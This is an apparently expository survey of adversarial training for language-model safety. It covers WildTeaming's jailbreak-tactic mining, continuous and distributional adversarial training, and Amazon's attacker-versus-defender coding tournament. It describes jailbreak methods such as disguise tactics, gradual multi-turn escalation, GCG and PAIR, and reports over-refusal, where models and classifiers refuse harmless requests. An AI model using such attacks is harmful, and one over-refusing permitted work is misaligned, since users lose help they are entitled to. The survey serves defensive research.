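Larger models trained with reinforcement learning were harder to attack, as measured by the preference model's score. But they had been trained to maximise that score, and the workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with model size. In earlier work, a prompt with 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant had reduced toxic output on a fixed set of test prompts, but in this experiment it made no noticeable difference against people attacking the model.

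The data has some of the weaknesses of other crowdsourced attacks. Roughly 50 workers produced about 80% of it, and a few filled in the same template repeatedly. Reviewers often disagreed about what counted as success. Even after the team reduced the ratings to success or failure, agreement between the attackers and three reviewers was only 0.49 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was also unclear whether workers could judge answers to technical requests. Anthropic's staff found kinds of attack that the released dataset lacks.

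A preference pair consists of two replies, one ranked above the other, and both may be bad. A developer can instead train the model to imitate a good reply, but someone has to write it. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), by researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions, shows why preferred replies are a poor substitute. A model trained on existing public safety data, including preferred replies from Anthropic's pairs, answered 66.0% of the direct harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test, compared with 59.1% for a model with no safety training. The researchers suspect that many of the preferred replies were only the less bad of two bad replies.

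### Jailbreaks from real conversations

WildTeaming gets its attacks from chatbot users whom nobody had asked to attack anything. The process has two stages, mining and composing:

1. The team took conversations from two public collections of chatbot logs and kept those that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged.
2. It ran the prompts on a model with light safety training and kept about 16,850 that produced harmful replies, according to a safety classifier.
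3. The researchers read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics, mostly changes to a request's style, format, genre or context.
4. GPT-4 went through the full set, separated each underlying request from the tactics around it, and described any new tactic it found.
5. The team grouped tactics with similar definitions, which reduced 105,438 instances to 5,688 distinct tactics.
6. To compose an attack, a program picked several tactics at random and had a language model use them to rewrite a direct harmful request.
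7. Two filters discarded rewrites that had drifted off the subject or were no longer risky.

The list of tactics is long partly because many conversations were searched. The mined prompts average 6.3 tactics each, slightly fewer than the 6.6 in an existing collection of human-written jailbreaks. More importantly, prompts in three public safety-training datasets contained only about two tactics each, so models trained on them had seen few elaborate attacks.

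Combining tactics at random is most useful for finding a variety of attacks. WildTeaming, which uses this approach, found at least one successful attack on GPT-4 for 79.9% of 159 harmful requests. PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly revises its attack on another, did so for 78.6%. To measure variety, the researchers gave each method 30 tries per request and counted the distinct successful attacks. They then averaged the percentages of requests with at least one, two, three, four and five distinct successes.

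Safety training needs varied attacks because a model that has seen many versions of one attack may still fail on a different one. One comparison scored methods on the variety of attacks they found, and a method that always found one attack but never a second would score 20%. AutoDAN, which evolves attacks from human-written ones, scored between 19% and 20% on all four open models in the comparison. On GPT-4, WildTeaming scored 60.1% and PAIR 44.9%.

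The researchers used the method to build WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 prompts with replies.

| Kind of prompt | Number | Reply to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | 50,050 | Refusal |
| Direct harmless lookalike | 50,050 | Helpful answer |
| Disguised harmful request | 82,728 | Refusal |
| Disguised harmless lookalike | 78,706 | Helpful answer |

GPT-4 wrote the direct requests and GPT-3.5 wrote the replies. The direct lookalikes are harmless requests that share keywords or a sensitive subject with harmful ones, such as a question about how to "eliminate" the risk of bacteria in raw sushi. The program created the disguised lookalikes by applying jailbreak tactics to harmless requests. One asks about prejudice against left-handed people using coded terms and an imaginary set of rules.

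WildJailbreak is only partly a product of adversarial data collection. The mined prompts had each beaten a model, but the new prompts built from their tactics did not have to beat one. Filters checked the new prompts for subject and risk, not for whether they fooled the model that would be trained on them. In this respect the dataset resembles Sinha and colleagues' machine-written imitations of human attacks.

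### Why the harmless half matters

To see what each kind of prompt contributed, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on general instructions plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The full mixture had 300,000 general instructions, with refusals removed, and 50,000 prompts of each of the four kinds. The table gives percentages, and lower is better in every column. "Outside jailbreaks" are human-written prompts from another project, and the last column comes from XSTest, a separate set of prompts for testing over-refusal.

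| Safety data in training | Direct harmful, answered | Disguised harmful, answered | Outside jailbreaks, answered | Disguised harmless, refused | Direct harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| All four kinds | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Harmful only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 54.4 | 10.0 |
| Direct only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Direct harmful only | 5.0 | 58.2 | 49.3 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
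| Disguised only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Disguised harmful only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 44.3 | 54.8 | 7.2 |

When trained on all four kinds of safety data, the model answered 1.7% of disguised harmful requests, down from 71.0% without safety data, and refused 4 of the 250 disguised harmless ones. When trained only on harmful prompts, it answered even fewer disguised harmful requests but refused 136 of the 250 disguised harmless ones.

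Without the 50,000 disguised harmless requests, every disguised prompt in the safety data would be harmful, and a model could fit the data perfectly by refusing anything with an elaborate disguise, whatever the user is asking for. This shortcut is like telling stars from moons by their position. When the harmless requests are included, half the disguised prompts should be answered, so the shortcut is wrong on half of them and the model has to take the request itself into account.

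The same reasoning applies to any boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer. Training on harmful requests that got through pushes the boundary outwards, so the model refuses more. The ordinary instructions in the mixture do little to limit this, because they look nothing like jailbreaks. Harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks fall between these two kinds of training example, and the model ends up refusing them. Dinan and colleagues' classifier probably lost precision for the same reason, since its harmless examples were small talk.

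*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that the harmful prompts used in refusal training contain harmless wording as well as harmful wording, and that either can become a "refusal trigger", a cue that makes the model refuse. The paper reports that accounting for these triggers during fine-tuning gives a better balance between blocking jailbreaks and answering harmless requests than earlier methods do.

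Training on the lookalikes may also have made the model harder to attack. It answered 14.0% of the outside jailbreaks when its training data included them, compared with 36.7% when it trained on harmful prompts alone. The lookalikes may have taught the model to recognise a jailbreak by the underlying request rather than the disguise, which could help it catch disguises it hadn't seen. But the versions trained without some kinds of prompts may also have had fewer safety examples, which could account for part of the difference.

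Neither direct nor disguised prompts were enough on their own for safety training. The model trained only on direct prompts still answered 57.5% of disguised harmful requests, and the model trained only on disguised prompts answered 20.8% of direct harmful requests.

The low refusal rate on disguised harmless requests would probably be higher on prompts from another source, because the test and training prompts came from the same program. On XSTest, leaving the lookalikes out of training raised refusals only from 8.8% to 10.0%. The evidence that one-sided data causes severe over-refusal therefore comes mainly from harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks, which ordinary users rarely write. Less severe errors on ordinary questions could still matter more in practice, because people ask so many of them.

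Safety training on this scale did little harm to the model's general ability. Its score on one test of general conversation rose from 5.84 to 6.29, and its win rate on another fell from 75.9% to 74.6%. In a smaller experiment with 150,000 general instructions, adding 2,000 safety examples produced a clear improvement. It took up to 60,000 safety examples to reach a combined score above 95% for rejecting harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

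### Refusal and over-refusal in current models

The trade-off is harder to see across different models than in the Llama 2 experiments, which varied the training data for one model. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the share of harmless requests a model refused and the share of harmful ones it answered. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests. Airavata, which refused the largest share, still answered 11.70% of harmful requests, while Llama 3 8B refused 11.12% of harmless requests and answered only 0.30% of harmful ones.

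With 21 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.41, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Developers may still face a trade-off even if the correlation is near zero. If models differed only in how cautious they were, those that refused more harmless requests would answer fewer harmful ones. But models also differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and a model that does this badly can refuse many harmless requests and also answer many harmful ones.

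Developers' reports on recent models show both patterns. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in cybersecurity tests of its coding tool but also refused more legitimate ones, as a developer would expect from moving the boundary. By contrast, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 consistently responded safely to harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

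In a safety overview accompanying the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI describes the model as a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol. This means that a gain on one measure did not come at the expense of the other. The two measures are handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding needless refusals. Such a gain can come partly from replies that are neither a full answer nor a refusal. Many questions about biology or computer security are safe to answer in general terms but not in detail, so a developer can reward a useful answer that leaves out the dangerous part.

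In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) argue that when a model reasons before answering, the reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision it has already made. Their training encourages the model to explore harmful lines of thought but still give a safe answer. Exploring what a request could lead to helps the model tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and they report less over-refusal and better resistance to attacks that tamper with the reasoning. Developers would presumably have to hide this reasoning from users.

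Users of a model that seldom over-refuses may still run into many refusals, because developers often add separate classifiers that block or redirect requests. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 itself on topics covered by the company's usage policy. But *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that safeguards hand queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set these safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model sooner, and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

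The rate is much higher than that average in some fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of them, and the safeguards flagged science questions as biology or cybersecurity. For researchers in these fields, the classifiers mattered far more than the model's own low rate of over-refusal.

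Fable 5.1's classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was more capable in cybersecurity, so the classifiers still blocked some harmless requests and were more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

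## Training on computed perturbations

In all the cases so far, people or programs wrote the attacks as text. In another approach, developed for image classifiers, a program calculates the change to an input that would harm the model most, then trains the model on the changed input. This protects chat models well against scrambled or machine-optimised text, but less well against ordinary phrasings that the training prompts didn't cover. In 2026 a team at the Technical University of Munich tried to fill that gap by generating more varied prompts before perturbing them.

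### The min-max objective

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed this kind of training as two nested problems:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is the correct output and θ stands for the model's parameters. The perturbation δ is a change added to the input, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, usually all those below a certain size. L is the loss, which is high when the model does badly, and E is the average over the training data. The inner step searches for the δ that raises the loss most while θ is fixed, and the outer step then adjusts θ to lower the loss at that δ.

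Wallace and colleagues needed about a day for each round of human attacks, whereas training on computed perturbations generates new attacks at every model update. Nobody validates these examples, because the limit on δ is supposed to keep their labels correct. A tiny change to the pixels cannot turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog.

### Why researchers perturb embeddings

The inner step uses the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. A word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, so attacks on text such as GCG use gradients to guess which tokens to swap and then try the swaps. This is slow. According to *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the fastest attacks of this kind take about one GPU-minute per example.

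A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers, and its later layers turn these into further lists called activations. A program can make small changes to the embeddings or the activations.

Suppose a harmful prompt has an embedding of two numbers, (1, −1). The model multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 4, then adds the results to get a score of −1. The probability of a harmful reply is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), or 27%, and the loss is −log(1 − p).

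1. **Inner step.** The loss rises fastest in the direction (3, 4). If δ can have a length of at most 0.5, the worst choice is (0.3, 0.4). The embedding becomes (1.3, −0.6), the score becomes 1.5 and the probability of a harmful reply rises to 82%.
2. **Outer step.** One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 changes the model's weights from (3, 4) to about (1.94, 4.49). The probability falls to 46% for the perturbed embedding and 7% for the original.
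3. **Next inner step.** The old δ is no longer the worst one. A new δ of the same length, pointing in the direction of the new weights, gives 47%.

In a real model the gradient changes as the input moves, so the inner step takes several small moves instead of one. Probably no word has the embedding (1.3, −0.6), so someone who can only type may be unable to send the model this input. It is not obvious that training on such inputs should help against adversarial text.

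### Continuous and latent training

It does help, as Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues found in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024). Their method, usually called continuous adversarial training or CAT, starts with a harmful prompt, a harmful reply and a refusal. The inner step changes the prompt's embeddings to make the harmful reply likelier. The outer step then lowers this loss:

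loss = log p(harmful reply | x + δ) − log p(refusal | x + δ)

A second term trains the model on ordinary conversations so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. Calculating attacks on embeddings took orders of magnitude less computation than searching for text attacks. Training on the embedding attacks made five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters much more robust to three kinds of text attack.

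Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations at a hidden layer instead. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2024), the attack makes the harmful reply more likely and the harmless one less likely, and training does the reverse. The starting text does not have to be harmful. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) uses 66 statements about personality traits and perturbs the activations towards responses that conflict with those traits.

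Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation of why protection carries over from embeddings to text. They study a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt, and prove an upper bound on its error when an attacker alters some of those examples. The main term of the bound has σ⁴ + ε⁴ in its denominator, where ε is the largest perturbation allowed in training and σ is the smallest singular value of the embedding matrix (the smallest factor by which the matrix scales any direction). Training with larger perturbations therefore lowers the bound. However, a constant term remains however large ε is, and the proof covers only a linear model, so the result helps explain the transfer but does not predict how robust a chat model will be.

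Their experiments also suggest that CAT reduces answer quality more than its inventors reported. They had Llama 3 70B judge each model's answers against those of an older OpenAI model. CAT cut GCG's success rate on Mistral 7B from 74.6% to 7.4%, but Mistral's win rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8%. Qwen 2.5 7B's win rate fell less, from 91.1% to 77.1%. Fu and Wang added a term that evens out the singular values. It raised Vicuna 7B's win rate from 36.7% to 65.1% but let more attacks through, and it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's win rate from 45.7% to 29.7%.

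### Generating the prompts before perturbing them

A perturbation stays close to one prompt. If the training set has a few hundred prompts, most of the ways a person might ask for the same thing are not close to any of them. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why a model can resist an elaborate optimised attack but answer when someone puts the request in the past tense or translates it into a less common language.

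Their remedy depends on a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it is suited to producing a reply to a given prompt. A diffusion model can fill in blanks anywhere in a text, so it can also start from a reply and produce a prompt that might have led to it. Distributional adversarial training, or DAT, works as follows:

1. The researchers took the harmful behaviours in the training portion of HarmBench, each with the opening of a reply that agrees to help.
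2. For each behaviour, a diffusion model called LLaDA 8B filled in 1,000 different prompts that fitted the reply.
3. The team ran these on the model it wanted to protect, and a judge model scored how harmful the answers were.
4. It kept the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour, 1,600 in all.
5. It then trained the model with CAT on these prompts, along with ordinary conversations on which the model had to stay close to its original behaviour.

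The third and fourth steps are adversarial filtering, so the method combines the two traditions. The perturbations change at every update, but the prompts stay the same. Hu and colleagues limit the number of inner steps (20 for Llama 3 8B and 40 for Qwen 2.5 14B) but put no practical limit on the size of δ. They can do this because a perturbed prompt, unlike an image perturbed to train a classifier, doesn't have to keep its meaning. The model should never give the harmful reply, whatever the input.

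A short theorem supports the first half of the method. If the generated prompts differ from natural ones by at most ε on average in total variation (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event), and the absolute value of the loss never exceeds M, then the average losses on generated and natural prompts differ by at most 2Mε. With M = 2 and ε = 0.1, for instance, they differ by at most 0.4. But Hu and colleagues assume that ε is small and do not measure it for LLaDA. The theorem also bounds only the average loss, so it does not rule out the single successful prompt that an attacker needs.

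### What the combination improved

Hu and colleagues tested the models on 100 harmful behaviours from another collection, JailbreakBench, with five kinds of attack. Besides using GCG and PAIR, they scrambled the letters and capitals of a request in 1,000 ways, repeated the plain request 1,000 times, and tried 1,024 prompts written by the diffusion model. An attack counted as successful if any attempt produced a harmful answer.

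They compared DAT with CAT, LAT, *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) and Circuit Breakers. MixAT adds text attacks to continuous training because perturbations alone miss some of the weaknesses that text attacks exploit. Circuit Breakers redirects the internal activations that go with harmful replies. The results below are for Llama 3 8B, in percent. The last column is compliance on XSTest, where higher is better.

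| Training | GCG | PAIR | Scrambled text | Plain request, repeated | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit Breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Generated prompts, no perturbations | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
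| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

On Qwen 2.5 14B, at least one attack succeeded for 18% of behaviours after DAT, compared with 75% after MixAT and 93% after CAT.

DAT's lead comes almost entirely from the diffusion prompts, which were generated by the same method as its training prompts. Without that attack, the "any attack" figure for Llama would be at most 10% for MixAT and at most 18% for DAT, so DAT might well have come second. The test behaviours did come from a different collection, and the diffusion prompts are arguably natural, since they were more varied than other attacks and worked on more models that they hadn't been aimed at. But the evaluation includes no past-tense or translated requests, the two failures that motivated the work. It is therefore good evidence that DAT protects against one powerful attack, but does little to show that DAT covers ordinary language.

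The row without perturbations is the most useful one for comparing the two traditions. Training on the 1,600 generated prompts alone protected the model against similar text, cutting the success of new diffusion prompts from 98% to 23%, but scrambled text still worked for 88% of behaviours. Adding perturbations reduced the 88% to zero, so they protected the model against odd-looking input that nobody had collected.

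Effective prompts were also worth much more than ineffective ones. With compliance held equal, a model trained on the 16 best prompts per behaviour resisted diffusion prompts for 78% of test behaviours, and one trained on the 16 worst for 39%. A single effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%. Kaushik and colleagues had found the reverse for reading comprehension, probably in part because of bad questions. Here a bad label is less likely, since the right response to every prompt is a refusal and a judge had confirmed that the prompt produced something harmful. (The 78% implies a 22% attack rate, not the 32% in the table, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.)

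### Over-refusal again

After DAT, Llama's compliance with harmless requests on XSTest fell from 66.0% to 46.4%, and Qwen's fell from 74.8% to 46.4%. Multiple-choice scores changed little. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama scored 63.8% before DAT and 63.9% after, and Qwen lost less than two points. "Maintains utility" is therefore a fair description only of the knowledge scores.

All the methods that perturb embeddings or activations have this problem. Circuit Breakers seems to avoid it, but its training data included XSTest. As in safety training on text, one likely cause is a shortage of harmless requests that look harmful, since step five adds only ordinary conversations. Unlimited perturbations may make the problem worse, since they can move a prompt far from its original meaning while the model still learns to refuse it. The perturbations lowered XSTest compliance from 53.6%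 to 46.4%. None of these experiments added disguised harmless requests like those in WildJailbreak, which would be the obvious thing to test.

Hu and colleagues varied the strength of the term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. At each level of compliance, DAT resisted diffusion prompts better than CAT and MixAT, and when its compliance was close to the original model's, it was about as robust as the earlier methods. A developer can therefore recover some helpfulness by strengthening this term, though the model loses some robustness.

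Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, left the attacks alone and changed how much each one counts. Instead of averaging the losses, their method, WARDEN, gives more weight to the prompts the model handles worst. In a simplified form, with losses L and a setting t:

combined loss = t × log( average of e^(L/t) )

If two prompts have losses of 1 and 3 and t is 1, the harder one gets 88% of the weight. On Mistral 7B, this weighting lowered the average success rate of four attacks to 20.6%, from 44.1% with a continuous method called CAPO, and the model still answered 38 of 40 simple harmless questions. On Zephyr 7B, the same change lowered the attack success rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the model answered only 19 of the harmless questions, down from 39. A drop that large would rule out most uses of the model, and the attack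 success rate alone would not reveal it.

### Perturbations, text and larger models

Computed perturbations provide a lot of robustness for the computation they require. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares LAT with a method that keeps refreshing a pool of text attacks. On a film-review classifier built from Llama 3.1 8B, each training step took about 167 trillion operations with LAT and 3,750 trillion with text attacks. After training, GCG succeeded against the LAT model 2% of the time and against the text-trained model 58% of the time, though more rounds might have helped the text-trained model.

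Even so, the inner search takes about two-thirds of LAT's computation. He, Lin and colleagues reduced LAT's total computation by 29.6% on average, partly by calculating attacks on a copy of the model with a quarter of certain neurons removed, but GCG's success rate on the Llama classifier rose from 2% to 15%. Removing half the neurons from a smaller model's copy saved more computation but ruined the defence, with GCG succeeding 89% of the time. These models only sort text into categories, so the results don't show how the shortcut would affect a chat model.

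Unlike perturbations, adversarial text can be reused to train other models. A perturbation is a list of numbers that fits one model's embeddings at one moment in training. Chen and colleagues searched for text prompt injections against Llama 3.1 8B during its training and later reused them to train Qwen 3.6 27B. With the same training loss, the average success rate of three adaptive attacks on Qwen fell from 92.6% to 38.0%, and with a better loss it fell to 9.2%. People can also read the text and remove bad examples, which they can't do with embeddings.

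Chen and colleagues trained the 8B model in six set-ups with embedding perturbations to defend against prompt injection. Attacks on a standard test succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on simple fixed text. The set-up that took ten inner steps between sentences also cut a knowledge score from 46.5% to 25.9%. These results are discouraging but not decisive, because the test used fixed attacks, which already rarely succeeded against the text-trained model. Adaptive attacks still succeeded against that model about 90% of the time, so they could have revealed a benefit, but Chen and colleagues didn't run them on the six perturbed versions.

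The largest model in any of these perturbation experiments had 14 billion parameters. A company has full access to its own model, so it could run the inner search on a much larger one, and 1,600 prompts are few enough to keep the computation manageable. The robustness results are harder to extend to production systems, because DAT trained on sequences of at most 128 tokens and was tested against attacks on single requests, while production systems hold long conversations and read whole documents. Production systems also start from far more varied safety data, which may already provide much of what the diffusion prompts added for Llama 3 8B. The mechanism behind the over-refusal doesn't obviously depend on model size, so a developer who tries this on a production model will probably need harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones from the start.

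## Competitions that produce training data for code and mathematics

Crowd workers can write trick questions about a Wikipedia passage, but few can find a security flaw in a program or set a hard mathematics problem, so developers who want difficult training examples in such fields have to get them another way. Amazon ran a tournament in which university teams built bots to attack and defend coding assistants. Researchers at Tencent and three universities had two copies of one model compete, one setting mathematics problems for the other. Both contests produced data that raised a model's scores. Amazon checked the results with a code scanner and human experts. The mathematics system instead took its answer key from the model it was training, and the key became less accurate with every round.

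### Amazon's tournament

Contests like this are older than chat models. In *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016), some teams wrote secure software to a published specification and other teams looked for flaws in it. *CommonsenseQA 2.0* turned question writing into a game in which players tried to mislead a rival AI. Goyal, Sahai and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Arena*, describe a version in which programs do the attacking. Ten teams from universities in the United States and Europe took part, and the contest worked as follows:

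1. Amazon gave five defending teams a coding model with 8 billion parameters. They could retrain it and add small filters before and after it.
2. Five attacking teams built bots that played the part of a user. A bot tried to get insecure code, malicious code or detailed help with a cyberattack.
3. In each tournament, every attacker met every defender in 200 conversations. A conversation had at most five prompts and five replies.
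4. A code scanner and a panel of experts decided who had won each conversation.
5. Amazon ranked the attackers against one another, and the defenders likewise.
6. The teams received the rankings and the labelled conversations, and improved their systems before the next tournament.

The contest had three tournaments and a final, with 13 practice runs, and produced more than 96,000 conversations. Amazon labelled the roughly 20,000 from the official tournaments and removed incomplete ones, leaving 19,683.

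After the first tournament, attackers complained that they learned too little about each opponent from 200 conversations. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that Amazon then added 200 unscored conversations per match-up before each tournament. A bot could adapt to what it found in these conversations, but its builders could not intervene. Amazon also shuffled the teams' identities each time to encourage methods that work against any opponent.

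Attackers did better when they started with harmless requests and introduced the malicious aim gradually over several turns. A test made of single prompts would miss this.

### Rewarding variety and usefulness

An attacker that finds one successful prompt could win by repeating it, and a defender could win by refusing everything. Amazon adjusted the scores to discourage both:

attacker's score = attack success rate × D / 100

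defender's score = defence success rate × (U / 100)⁴

D is a variety score out of 100 that falls as an attacker's successful conversations share more wording. U measures how well the defender does on harmless tasks compared with Amazon's original model, and cannot exceed 100.

In the third tournament, one attacker beat a particular defender in 19% of conversations, but its D was only 60, which reduced its score to 11.4. Most values of D were above 90 and changed little. D compares wording, so an attacker could score well by paraphrasing a single idea. Goyal and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to reward paraphrases, but D is therefore weak evidence that the attacks used varied strategies.

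They also measured how far apart the conversations were in a language model's internal representation. Conversations from different attacking teams were about 11% further apart than conversations from the same team, so using several teams added some variety of content, but not much by this measure.

Defenders faced a much harsher penalty. In the first tournament, one defender stopped 87.1% of attacks but had a U of 74.7, which cut its score to 27.1. It finished behind a defender that stopped only 50.3% of attacks but was as useful as the original model. By the third tournament, every defender had a U above 95.

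Amazon made the harmless tasks harder as the contest went on. It disguised some coding problems with the attackers' own jailbreak techniques and began some conversations with a malicious request before asking for something harmless. These tasks serve the same purpose as the disguised harmless requests in WildJailbreak.

### Deciding who won

The scanner, Amazon CodeGuru, checks code for security flaws without running it. If it found a flaw of at least medium severity in any of the defender's Python code, the attacker won. Otherwise, three people with cybersecurity experience decided by majority vote whether the defender had complied with a malicious request.

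Both checks make mistakes. Scanners of this kind sometimes flag safe code, and Goyal and colleagues could not practically verify each result by hand or by running the code. The experts judged the attacker's intent. If a request was malicious and the defender replied with any code, the attacker won, even if the code was harmless. Sahai and colleagues chose this rule because checking every program for malice is tedious and error-prone.

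Even with this simpler rule, and guidelines that Amazon had revised five times, the experts often disagreed. Fleiss's kappa was 0.385, lower than the 0.49 in Anthropic's red-teaming study, although kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. Goyal and colleagues give the votes for 3,900 conversations. The attacker won 593 of these, 369 of them by two votes to one. Holding more conversations averages out random errors in the rankings but does not correct wrong labels, which developers later train on.

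### How the attacks changed

The published counts show how often attackers won, as a percentage of the 5,000 conversations in each tournament.

| Tournament | Insecure code | Malicious code or explanations | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3 | 11.7 | 31.1 |
| 2 | 27.6 | 4.7 | 32.3 |
| 3 | 20.8 | 3.6 | 24.3 |

Sahai and colleagues' claim that the defenders became consistently safer holds for malicious requests, but the overall attack success rate rose slightly in the second tournament because attackers got better at obtaining insecure code. Like a vMER, these rates depend on the skill of both attackers and defenders.

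Attackers moved towards eliciting insecure code because it was easier to get. A defender can refuse a malicious request, but to avoid insecure code it has to write a working program with no flaws. The scoring may also have contributed, because a resource leak (failing to release a file or connection) scored the same as a flaw that lets an intruder run commands. The later data therefore contains few successful malicious requests. Goyal and colleagues suggest scoring attackers by the harmonic mean of their success rates on the two goals, which is low if either rate is low.

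A team's best attacks also lost value once the defenders had trained on them, so rankings changed a lot between tournaments. If only the final counts, teams have a reason to hold back their best methods. Goyal and colleagues recommend counting every tournament and running smaller ones more often. The 2026 contest planned six rounds between March and August before its final, according to Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge*.

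### Training an open model on the conversations

To test whether the data was useful outside the contest, Goyal and colleagues ran two experiments in which they fine-tuned Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model that had not taken part. For secure coding, they used conversations in which the scanner found no flaw, and for malicious requests, those in which the experts found no malicious help. The test for each experiment came from CyberSecEval, a public collection of security tests for language models.

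| Test | Training conversations | Before | After | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code (CyberSecEval-Instruct) | 9,942 | 72.60% | 86.01% | 13.41 | 18.47% |
| Refusal of malicious requests (CyberSecEval-MITRE) | 13,336 | 57.10% | 73.90% | 16.80 | 29.42% |

The paper's headline improvements of 18.47% and 29.42% are relative. The absolute gains are smaller but substantial, and the share of insecure answers fell by almost half, from 27.4% to 14.0%.

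Goyal and colleagues report no test of how fine-tuning affected Mistral's ordinary coding ability. The tournament's usefulness scores are for the defenders, not the fine-tuned Mistral. Many of the defenders' replies were refusals, so training on them could teach the model to refuse harmless requests too. The MITRE test would not detect this, because it only measures how often the model refuses malicious requests.

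Some of the secure-coding gain may also come from familiarity with the test. Amazon used CyberSecEval-Instruct prompts as starting points for one of its harmless coding tasks and gave teams samples of these tasks to practise on. Several attackers built attacks by altering such samples, so some training conversations may resemble the test prompts.

The selection also differs from the earlier cases because Mistral was trained on conversations that the defenders had handled well, not on their failures. The contest therefore mainly supplied good replies to difficult prompts, which avoids the problem of having a harmful reply but no good one to replace it. But the experiments had no comparison model trained on the same amount of ordinary secure code, or on replies to prompts that nobody had designed as attacks. The results therefore show that the data is useful, but not how much the competition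 added. Goyal and colleagues conclude that later tournaments produced more effective data, but their fine-tuning experiments pool all the tournaments and can't show this.

### Two copies of one model

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without teams and experts altogether. They start with a model that has had no instruction training and make two copies, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. One round goes like this:

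1. The Challenger writes problems, and the Solver answers each one ten times.
2. The Solver's most common answer becomes the label.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the Challenger for problems on which about half the Solver's answers match the label.
4. The improved Challenger writes 8,000 problems. The program keeps those where three to seven of the Solver's ten answers match the label.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the Solver on these problems, with a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.
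6. The next round starts with the improved Solver.

R-Zero is meant more to improve a model's reasoning than to make it robust. The Challenger looks for problems that the Solver can sometimes solve. Huang, Yu and colleagues did not test the Solver against hostile inputs or problems padded with irrelevant detail. OpenAI, by contrast, uses self-play to harden its models against prompt injection. R-Zero belongs here because it follows the same cycle as dynamic collection.

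### Why an even split is most useful

If p is the share of the Solver's answers that match the label, the Challenger's basic reward is:

r = 1 − 2|p − ½|

The reward is 1 when five of ten answers match, 0.2 when nine match and 0 when all ten do. The program then subtracts a repetition penalty, equal to the share of the batch made up of similarly worded problems, and sets any negative result to zero. If 32 of 128 problems are near-copies of one another, each of those 32 loses 0.25.

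The target is one half because the Solver's training method compares several answers to the same problem and makes the better ones more likely. Assuming for now that the labels are right, there is nothing to compare if all ten answers are correct or all ten are wrong. Nine correct answers and one wrong one form 9 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, while five of each form 25.

Huang, Yu and colleagues also give a more formal argument, based on earlier theory:

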